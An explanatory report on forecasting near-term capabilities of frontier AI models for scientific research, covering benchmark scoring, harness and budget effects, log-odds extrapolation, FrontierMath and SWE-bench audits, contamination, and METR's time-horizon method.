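# Forecasting near-term capabilities of frontier AI models for scientific research

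## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting the near-term capabilities of frontier AI models means estimating what the best general-purpose AI systems will be able to do about three months to two years from now. Forecasters extrapolate from past test results, or ask experts or AI systems themselves. Research groups need these forecasts because a grant or a hire commits them for longer than any one model stays current.

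A laboratory that studies gene activity in tumours might apply in late 2026 for a three-year grant, with a full-time data analyst in the budget. The laboratory has to guess whether in 2028, the grant's second year, the analyst will still write the code that filters out bad samples, screen several hundred papers, choose the statistical model and propose the next experiment, or whether an AI model will do part of that work while the analyst checks it. If the laboratory leaves the budget as it is, it is still forecasting that little will change.

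Scientists already use models for some of this work. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) cites OpenAI figures for June and July 2026. Reading and acquiring knowledge made up more than 35% of scientific requests to ChatGPT, writing and communication more than 30%, and generating ideas and hypotheses 7%. Software development made up nearly 30% of the use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. *Масштабы и направления использования ИИ российскими учеными* (CNews, 2026) reports on a survey that was not run by an AI company. The Higher School of Economics questioned 1,209 researchers in Russia in May 2026 and found that they used AI most often to find information, work with literature and translate. About a third of those in the natural and technical sciences used it for code. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) also lists data analysis and experiment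 planning as uses. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, three computer scientists used GPT-5.5 Pro to develop a proof about how efficiently computers can solve certain geometry problems, then validated and refined it themselves.

All of these figures count what people ask for, and a request is no evidence of a good answer.

### A score, a result, or access

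"Will AI do our analysis in 2028?" can mean several things. The asker may want to know how models will score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. They may instead want to know what models will achieve in real research, on the laboratory's own data. Or they may be asking about access, meaning when a developer will release the model, what it will cost, and which uses the terms will permit.

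An invented example shows how far apart these can come. Suppose the laboratory writes down one prediction of each kind for 30 June 2028:

- **Score:** some model will solve 80% of TumourBench, an imaginary public set of gene-activity tasks.
- **Result:** some model will turn the laboratory's raw files into an analysis that its statistician accepts unchanged, for at least 18 of 20 datasets.
- **Access:** the laboratory will have a contract to run one of that day's best models on patient data for under $50 a dataset.

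The prediction about the benchmark score could come true while the others fail. Suppose a developer reports that its model scores 84% on TumourBench, where every table is clean. In the laboratory's files, two clinics have coded the same treatment differently. The model misses this, and only 11 datasets pass. Meanwhile, the developer sells the model only to a handful of drug companies.

The result could also come without a higher benchmark score or access to the model. Suppose researchers at a developer run the 20 datasets as a favour, using an unreleased model and software they built for the task, and 19 pass. Nobody submits that model to TumourBench, so the best score stays at 71%, and the laboratory can't buy it. Perhaps the most ordinary outcome is access alone. Prices fall, the hospital's lawyers sign the agreement, and the laboratory can use a model for $12 a dataset, but that model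 scores 71% on TumourBench and fails on half the data.

The analyst's job depends on both the result and the access. Scores are the easiest of the three to forecast because they come with numbers and dates.

Access to a model can depend on facts unrelated to the model itself. OpenAI's free programme for academics started with 10,000 researchers in summer 2026, with a plan for 100,000 through 2027, but only at selected universities with high research activity. Two equally good groups in the same city could therefore have different access to the same model. Capability scores don't account for access either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates a capability score for each model from its benchmark results, leaves out speed and price.

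### What a capability claim has to contain

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist on a given date, whether or not it has been released. The frontier models of June 2028 probably don't exist yet, so a forecast about them is not about any current product.

A capability is what a model can do on a stated kind of task, with a stated set of tools, budget and success rate. Changing any one of these conditions can change the result by more than the difference between rival models.

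A model gets its tools through the harness, the software around it in a test, which also sets its prompts, memory, number of attempts and spending limit. (Many papers call it a scaffold.) *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. Under the standard harness, the scores of six leading models spanned only 4.9 percentage points, about half the difference that changing the harness made for Opus 4.5. This is a position paper that takes its numbers from a public leaderboard and limits its thesis to long tasks and models of similar strength. Whether or not that thesis holds, a prediction that Opus 4.5 would reach 50% on SWE-bench Pro was correct with Claude Code and incorrect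 with the standard harness.

A harness can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares setups in which the harness carries out every critical step with setups in which the model must do so. Average scores are highest when the harness carries out the steps, but some models that tie in those setups differ when they have to work unaided.

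A score also depends on the budget, which evaluators usually count in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than published tests normally allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, though this estimate rests on only 12 problems and is uncertain by 11 points either way. On SWE-bench Pro, going from about 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. No general correction will convert a score at one budget into a score at another.

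The same experiments let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many disciplines, further submissions added 25.2 points when the software gave feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. The smaller gain is the relevant one for a laboratory, which has no answer key for its own research. Even that gain is inflated, because the scoring counted a run as solved if any submission was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

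Their study treats a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. That success rate is sensible for mapping what is possible, but a group that wants to run each dataset only once would have to check every result. The time horizon, a measure of how long a task models can complete, is reported at a specific success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also calls for specifying the token limit and what happens when the model hits it, the rule for extracting the answer, the prompt, the exact model version and subset of tasks, and the uncertainty. The token limit matters because a model that runs out of tokens before finishing its answer looks the same as one that cannot solve the problem.

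Published claims often omit much of this detail. In its July 2026 announcement of the academic programme, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solves 31.5% of the tasks in GeneBench Pro, a test of complex biological data analysis. The tumour laboratory would be interested in this figure, but the announcement doesn't give the tools, token budget or number of attempts behind it. A second group that measured 24% or 40% could not tell from the announcement whether its result contradicted OpenAI's.

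Benchmarks also wear out. Saturation is the point at which the best models score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, built an index for it from the best score $s_1$, the fifth-best score $s_5$ and the number of tasks $n$:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right], \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

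The index compares the gap between the top models' scores with the measurement noise. A value near 1 means the gap is too small to distinguish from noise. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated (0.7 or above).

That count needs some care because the index divides by $\sqrt{n}$, where ordinary statistics would divide by $n$, and this makes the noise look larger. A benchmark with 400 tasks and top scores of 92% and 88% gets an index of 0.84 with the square root and 0.03 without it. When Akhtar and colleagues divided by $n$ instead, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five categories. The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so five models stuck together at 40% would count, although the paper calls that stagnation. The 29 benchmarks therefore have trouble separating the top models, but AI hasn't necessarily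 mastered their tasks. A prediction that the best score on such a test will rise from 92% to 95% gives the laboratory almost no information about 2028.

### What makes a forecast testable

A testable forecast needs a date, a probability and resolution criteria (the written rule for deciding the outcome). "Models will soon do most of our data analysis" has none of these, so it can never turn out wrong. A forecast of a quantity gives an interval and the probability that the quantity will fall within it, such as an 80% chance that the best TumourBench score on 30 June 2028 will be between 65% and 90%.

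The laboratory might forecast a 40% probability that, by 30 June 2028, a model that the hospital allows on patient data will meet the following standard. Given the raw files and the written protocol, the model must produce an analysis that the statistician accepts unchanged, in one run costing under $50. It must do this for at least 18 of the 20 datasets that the group set aside in December 2026. The criteria should also cover routine problems, such as a corrupt dataset, a statistician who leaves, or a developer that withdraws the model shortly before the deadline.

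A forecast also needs to specify what it counts. OpenAI's summer figures put ideas and hypotheses at 7% of scientific requests to ChatGPT. UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* describes a later OpenAI report, not peer reviewed, on 1,819 scientists in the company's academic programme, over two-thirds of whom had used ChatGPT for this purpose. The samples differ, but the gap arises mainly because the first figure is a share of requests and the second is a share of people. A forecast that "idea generation will be a major use of AI in science" could resolve either way, depending on which is counted.

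*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI forecasters, solved this problem by filling in question templates with public data. One question is whether the number of protests in Niger will increase by at least 10% over the current month's value by the resolution date. *ForecastBench* uses such questions at several time horizons, from 7 days to 10 years. A laboratory can do the same at 3, 6, 12 and 18 months, which gives it a first score in spring 2027 instead of a single result after half the money is spent.

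### Calibration, the Brier score and two baselines

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Calibration can only be judged over dozens of questions, because a 40% forecast is compatible with either outcome on any single question. A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If 30% of a laboratory's questions resolve "yes", someone who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help the laboratory decide which tasks to stop hiring for.

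The Brier score penalises noncommittal forecasts as well as overconfident ones. For a stated probability $f$ and an outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score on one question is $(f - o)^2$. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

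It also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is $p$ but states $f$, she should expect a score of

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $f = p$. Exaggerating in either direction only makes the expected score worse. Scores are comparable only on the same questions, though, because anyone can look good by answering the easy ones. Karger and colleagues therefore require AI systems to answer everything, and on questions drawn from datasets they fill any gap with 50%.

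A score of 0.15 means little without knowing what a forecaster with no insight would have scored. Two simple rules can serve as the comparison. The "no change" rule assumes that the latest values will persist, so the best score and the price stay the same and the same tasks remain out of reach. The "trend continues" rule assumes that the recent rate of change will persist. If the best TumourBench score was 30% in late 2025 and 50% in late 2026, the first rule gives 50% for late 2027 and the second gives 70%. The trend rule requires some choices, such as the shape of the curve, because a straight line through those points passes 100% during 2029.

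Suppose the laboratory asks, for each of four steps in its work, whether a model will pass on 18 of the 20 datasets by June 2028. No model does so in 2026. The trend in the laboratory's own tests points to a pass on every step except experiment design. We turn the two rules into probabilities by assigning 90% to the outcome each one predicts. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Laboratory | No change | Trend continues | Outcome |
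|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code that filters samples | 90% | 10% | 90% | Yes |
| Screen the literature | 70% | 10% | 90% | Yes |
| Choose the statistical model | 40% | 10% | 90% | No |
| Design the next experiment | 10% | 10% | 10% | No |
| **Brier score** | **0.07** | **0.41** | **0.21** | |

The laboratory beats both rules here, and "no change" does worse than answering 50% throughout. But the ranking depends on one row. If an AI model had managed to choose the statistical model, the trend would have scored 0.01 and the laboratory 0.12. A group needs many more than four questions to tell whether its own judgement adds anything to the trend.

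## Extrapolating benchmark scores

Anyone who applies the "trend continues" rule has to choose a shape for the curve. A straight line eventually passes 100%, as the one for TumourBench did. Forecasters avoid this by fitting an S-curve, which climbs slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%.

### Why scores follow an S-curve

If models improve at a steady pace, their scores on a typical benchmark rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, because the benchmark has a few easy tasks, a few very hard ones and a large group in between. Before models can solve the middle group, a year of improvement adds only a few easy tasks to the score. The same improvement adds dozens of tasks as models pass through the middle group. After that, only the hardest tasks remain, and the score rises slowly towards 100%.

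Converting a score $p$ to log-odds turns this curve into a straight line:

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. On this scale, the seven points from 88% to 95% count for as much progress as the 23 points from 50% to 73%.

The extrapolation takes four steps:

1. Convert an old score and a recent one to log-odds.
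2. Divide the difference by the time between them, which gives the rate.
3. Multiply the rate by the time from the recent score to the forecast date, and add the result to the recent log-odds.
4. Convert back to a percentage.

In a year, TumourBench's best score rose from 30% to 50%, or from −0.85 to 0 in log-odds. Adding 0.85 for each further year gives 70%, 84% and 93%. A straight line also gives 70% for 2027, because the S-curve is nearly straight around 50%. The two methods differ most near 0% and 100%, where scores on new and old benchmarks lie, respectively.

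All of this assumes that ability rises at a constant rate and that a perfect model would score 100%. Neither is safe.

### FrontierMath as a worked example

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the FrontierMath benchmark. The best score at the end of 2024 was 2%, or 24% including OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI reported the 24% itself, and o3's best result in Epoch's runs was about 18.7%. At the end of 2025, the best score was 40.7%.

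Starting from 2%, the log-odds rose from −3.89 to −0.38 during 2025, a gain of 3.52. Eight more months at that rate add 2.34. The log-odds in early September 2026 would then be about 1.97, which is a score of 88%. Other starting points give very different answers:

| Best score at end of 2024 | Log-odds | Gain during 2025 | Extrapolation to early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (without o3) | −3.89 | 3.52 | 88% |
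| 18.7% (o3, Epoch's runs) | −1.47 | 1.09 | 59% |
| 24% (o3, OpenAI's figure) | −1.15 | 0.78 | 54% |

The entire gap between 88% and 54% comes from whether o3's jump is counted in 2024 or 2025, which the formula doesn't determine. A forecaster who starts from 2% counts the jump as part of 2025's progress and so assumes that 2026 will bring gains on the same scale, while one who starts from 24% counts it in 2024 and assumes that nothing like it will happen again.

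The reported score in early September 2026 was about 94%. The line extrapolated from 2% came close to this, but the line from 24% missed by 40 points. Epoch corrected the problem set between the 40.7% and 94% results, so the two scores come from different versions of the test.

FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, provides a second check. Epoch added this set of 50 research-level problems on 11 July 2025, when the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, in January 2026. Extrapolating those two scores to early September gives about 85% if the trend is linear in log-odds and about 60% if it is linear in the score itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, so the log-odds extrapolation was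 much closer but still too low. The two FrontierMath checks aren't independent, since both end with a corrected problem set.

Forecasters can inspect a benchmark's tasks instead of extrapolating its scores, but on FrontierMath this was less accurate than extrapolation. Epoch's review of 2025 says that 75% had seemed a reasonable forecast for the end of that year, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, and models seemed likely to master both groups. The actual score was 40.7%. One explanation in the review is that the difficulty labels didn't separate the problems models could solve from those they couldn't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

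### From training compute to task scores

A release date is a proxy for everything that changed between one model and the next. Scaling laws use a more concrete input, training compute, which is the amount of arithmetic done to train a model. Forecasters use compute to predict the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token of a text, and then use the loss to predict its score on a task.

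Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who compared several ways of forecasting benchmark scores, use the form that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data were. Researchers estimate the five constants from completed training runs. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so for any compute budget they can find the $N$ and $D$ that give the lowest loss, and predict that loss before training the model. Predictions of loss have a good record. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that such laws hold over many orders of magnitude.

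Predicting a task score from loss is much less reliable. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a particular task may depend on very little of it. Many tasks also require a long run of correct steps, so smooth progress on the individual steps can produce a jump in the score. Suppose an analysis takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete 12% of analyses, compared with 36% at 95% accuracy per step and 82% at 99%.

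Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that a jump in scores under one scoring rule can be a smooth rise under another. But a laboratory that needs the whole analysis to be right must still use the rule that produces the jump. Owen found in 2024 that compute could predict average performance across a large collection of tasks but not performance on individual ones.

Two more things weaken the link. The law covers only the main stage of training, so it leaves out the later work that makes a model reason at length and the compute the model uses while answering. Developers also no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits an S-curve directly to the best score at each level of compute, without using the loss. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a more flexible curve gave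 largely the same result, which supports the S-shape. But the fit could include only models whose compute is known.

Developers have better data than outsiders and can extrapolate a model's progress while it is still training. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares ways of doing this, including power-law fits and predictors that learn from a developer's earlier runs, against a baseline that uses the run's most recent value.

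### One ability score for many benchmarks

A new benchmark has too few results to show a trend of its own. Latent-ability models get around this by assuming that one underlying ability explains a model's scores on every benchmark. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

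$$p_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When $C_m = D_b$, the model scores 50%. A computer finds the values of all three that best fit the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary.

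In log-odds, the formula becomes $L = \alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$, which is the same straight line as before with capability in place of time. A forecaster can therefore estimate the trend in $C$ from hundreds of results and apply it to a benchmark that has only a few. Suppose TumourBench has a difficulty of 166 and a steepness of 0.06. A model with an ECI of 166 would score 50%. If the best ECI rose to 180, the formula would predict a score of 70%.

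*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolates its capability trend to October 2028 and forecasts a gain of 1.8 units over three years, compared with a gap of about 0.9 units between GPT-4o and GPT-5. It calls this forecast naive. To use it, a laboratory would still need to know how difficult a test resembling its work is and how steeply scores on that test rise with capability.

A single ability score also hides differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI in September 2026, at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 on an index built only from mathematics benchmarks, but on the software index it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A group that mainly needs code would have picked the weaker model for that work if it had relied on the overall score.

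*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) measures how loosely two benchmarks can be connected. Across 34 models, it predicts the GPQA score from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks:

$$\text{GPQA} = 0.513 \times \text{SWE-bench} + 46.4$$

The 95% prediction interval extends 16.2 points either side of the prediction. For a model that scores 80% on the programming tasks, the equation predicts 87% on the science questions, with an interval from 71% to 104%. Forecasters prefer log-odds because they rule out impossible scores such as 104%. Even without the impossible scores, the interval is too wide to help someone decide whether a model is ready for a new field. The errors also vary by developer. Google's models scored 5.5 points higher on GPQA than the equation predicts, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower.

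A model's estimated ability score has no everyday meaning, so *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to make it interpretable by using it to predict how long a person would take to complete the hardest tasks the model can solve.

### A forecast for early 2026 and its outcome

Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods against one another. Two of them predict a benchmark score directly, from training compute or from release date. The other four first use compute or date to predict a general measure of ability, then use that measure to predict the benchmark score. For the general measure they tried two candidates:

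- **PC-1**, the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores. This is the weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, about 80% of it in earlier work by Ruan and colleagues.
- **Elo**, a rating borrowed from chess. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating.

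They then ran a backtest, a trial of each method on past data that it had not been fitted to. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The tests were six question-and-answer benchmarks. These are the typical errors for the best models of each period, in percentage points:

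| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting from release date with PC-1 did best in the backtest, but Pimpale and colleagues chose the route from release date to Elo to benchmark because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed to compute PC-1. That choice is reasonable, since with so few frontier models the 1.3-point difference between the two methods could easily be noise. A bigger worry is that some of the backtest's windows covered only two months, so it offers little evidence about the year-ahead forecasts the method was then used to make.

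The forecasts were for January 2026 and covered three benchmarks where models work with tools. Cybench contains cybersecurity competition tasks. RE-Bench contains machine-learning research problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human-expert performance gets 1. Each forecast had two versions, one for a simple harness and one for the best public harness, except on RE-Bench. The outcomes are the best scores at the end of 2025, taken from Epoch's review.

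| Benchmark | Best score at end of 2024 | Forecast, simple harness | Forecast, best public harness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high. The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low, and the forecast gain on RE-Bench was less than a quarter of the actual gain. All three forecasts were still more accurate than assuming no change in scores, which would have missed by 9 points on SWE-bench Verified, 47 points on Cybench and 0.52 on RE-Bench.

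The RE-Bench result warrants some caution because it covers only five of the seven problems and one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast that models would match experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The outcome fell inside that interval, but the interval was too wide to be useful for most budgets.

The forecasters had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they fitted their method mostly to models that predate reasoning models such as o1. Scores on Cybench and RE-Bench were indeed higher than forecast. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were lower, and the quality of its tasks may be part of the reason.

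### Sampling error

If a benchmark's $n$ tasks are a random sample of a wider kind of work, a score of $p$ has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The current version of FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 7.6 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 35% to 65%. The standard error for the same score on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would be 2.2 points.

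Extrapolating from two scores enlarges their error, because noise in either one also changes the slope. Suppose TumourBench consists of 43 tasks, freshly drawn each year. Scores of 30% and 50% in successive years give a forecast of 70% for the following year, but sampling error alone produces a 95% interval from 37% to 90%. That interval doesn't include uncertainty about whether the trend will last.

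When the tasks stay the same from year to year, much of this error cancels out, leaving the variation between runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems, a score of 13%. Only four of the problems were the same, so together the runs solved eight, or 17%.

Record scores also tend to overstate ability, because a record is the highest of several noisy scores. If five models would each solve half of all such tasks in the long run, and their errors on a 43-task test were independent, the best of the five would score about 59% on average. A forecaster who follows only the top score will therefore tend to start too high, especially on a small benchmark that many developers try.

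### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or answers end up in a model's training data. It raises the model's score without a matching gain on new work. Because contamination tends to grow as a benchmark ages, it looks like progress on a chart of scores over time.

Keeping benchmark problems secret helps, but someone usually has access. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 problems that were in Tier 4 when GPT-5 Pro was tested. Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, including five of the withheld ones. If access made no difference, about 3.3 of the eight would be expected to come from the withheld set. These results show no sign that access helped OpenAI's model, but eight problems are too few to rule it out.

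Using unsolved problems delays the risk that models have memorised the answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026. A model whose training data ends before then can't have memorised an answer. For a later model, Epoch can drop any problems solved before its training data ends and compare all models on the rest. Each dropped problem will make the test smaller and increase the standard error.

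### Faulty tasks

Errors in the answer key lower the highest score a capable model can reach. If only a share $c$ of the tasks is sound, the S-curve levels off at $c$ instead of 100%, and the forecaster should divide every score by $c$ before converting it to log-odds. Usually nobody knows $c$ until someone checks the tasks.

The estimate of $c$ for FrontierMath changed a great deal. Epoch AI originally had reviewers check a random subsample, and they found errors in about 1 problem in 20. OpenAI later found more errors than expected while testing its models, as henry reports, and Epoch began an audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searched for suspicious problems and mathematicians checked them one by one. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%. According to Epoch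 AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version of 12 June corrected 123 problems and dropped 5 in the three lower tiers, and corrected 12 and dropped 7 in Tier 4. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

These numbers change the FrontierMath forecast. The 128 faulty problems in the lower tiers made up 43% of the original 300. If every fault caused a correct answer to score zero, a perfect model would have scored 57% on the old set, and a score of 40.7% would have meant solving 71% of the sound problems. With $c = 0.57$, the extrapolation from 2% gives 98% for September 2026 and the one from 24% gives 85%. The reported 94% lies between them, whereas both extrapolations were too low without the correction.

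That assumption is probably too strong. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that by October 2025 models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and it would be quite a coincidence if those were all the sound problems. If only half of the faults blocked a correct answer, the two forecasts would be 93% and 66%. The correction clearly explains part of the gap between forecast and result, but how much depends on how many faults blocked a correct answer.

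SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be around 84%, below the forecast of 87%. This ceiling isn't strict, because Epoch counts 87% of the tasks as solved by at least one model. A model can pass a faulty test by luck or because it saw the original fix during training, and the audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems.

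Before this audit, Epoch had doubted in its review that faulty tasks were holding scores near 80%, because the error rate was between 5% and 10% in other analyses. Early estimates of the error rate were therefore too low on both benchmarks. When a score levels off below 100%, forecasters should consider faulty tasks as an explanation before concluding that models have stopped improving.

Some benchmarks change without a formal new version. An update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, and about a tenth of its tasks rely on live data from the web. Two OSWorld scores from different months may therefore differ because of the model, the tasks or the web data.

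### How quickly hard benchmarks saturate

FrontierMath came out on 7 November 2024, when leading models solved less than 2% of its problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest ones might go unsolved by AI for several years, henry recalls. When Epoch added Tier 4 the following July, it suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The model scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. That score corresponds to one wrong answer on the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

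Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.50% at the benchmark's launch in March 2026 and that Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Whether the benchmark is saturated therefore depends on the harness.

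Progress used to be slower. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists 43.9% for GPT-3 in May 2020 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 88.7% for GPT-4o four years later. In log-odds the rates compare as follows:

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later score | Time between | Log-odds gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% | 88.7% | 4 years | 0.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | about 94% (corrected set) | 20 months | 4.0 |
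| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% | 97.6% (corrected set) | 14 months | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% | 62.7% | under 6 months | over 11 |

The table overstates the typical pace of progress, since it contains benchmarks that became well known because models solved them. Scores on the recent tests also started near zero because the designers chose tasks that then-current models failed. A single new technique can then make many of those tasks solvable at once.

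A benchmark that saturates quickly is useful to forecasters only briefly. In its first months it has one or two scores near 0%, where a couple of lucky answers change the log-odds a lot. By the time it has enough results for a good fit, the best models may be above 90%. Extrapolating FrontierMath scores to 2028 today would give 99% or more, which is probably right but would not help the tumour laboratory.

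Moving to a harder benchmark brings back the original uncertainty. Astra has solved 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, or 3%. A year of progress would raise that to 5% at MMLU's rate, 62% at FrontierMath's, and 90% at Tier 4's. The two solved problems don't indicate which rate applies, and progress on problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades may not follow a smooth S-curve.

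Replacement benchmarks are also getting harder to build. In May 2026 Greg Burnham of Epoch argued that designers of reasoning benchmarks will have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only tasks, short tasks, answers that are easy to grade, and human experts who still outperform the models. Longer tasks and harder grading make each test more expensive, so forecasters may have fewer scores to extrapolate from.

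## Extrapolating the length of tasks that models complete

With every new benchmark, forecasters have to start again from one or two scores near zero. A scale based on working time avoids this because it can include both ten-second and ten-hour tasks. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published such a scale in March 2025. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans.

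A time horizon of two hours measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models typically finish such tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. People need seconds for the shortest and up to about 30 hours for the longest. METR gets from these tasks to a trend in five steps:

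1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can, with about four attempts per task. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of 1, 2 and 4 hours give 2 hours.
2. A model attempts every task six times with the same instructions, and a program scores the attempts.
3. METR fits an S-curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
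4. The points where this curve crosses 50% and 80% are the model's two time horizons.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve in step 3 as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

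Here $p$ is the model's chance of completing a task with human time $t$, $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability, and $\beta$ is the drop in log-odds each time the task gets twice as long. The formula resembles the one behind the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Solving it for the task length at success rate $q$ gives the time horizon:

$$h_q = 2^{\left(\alpha - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}, \qquad h_{50\%} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

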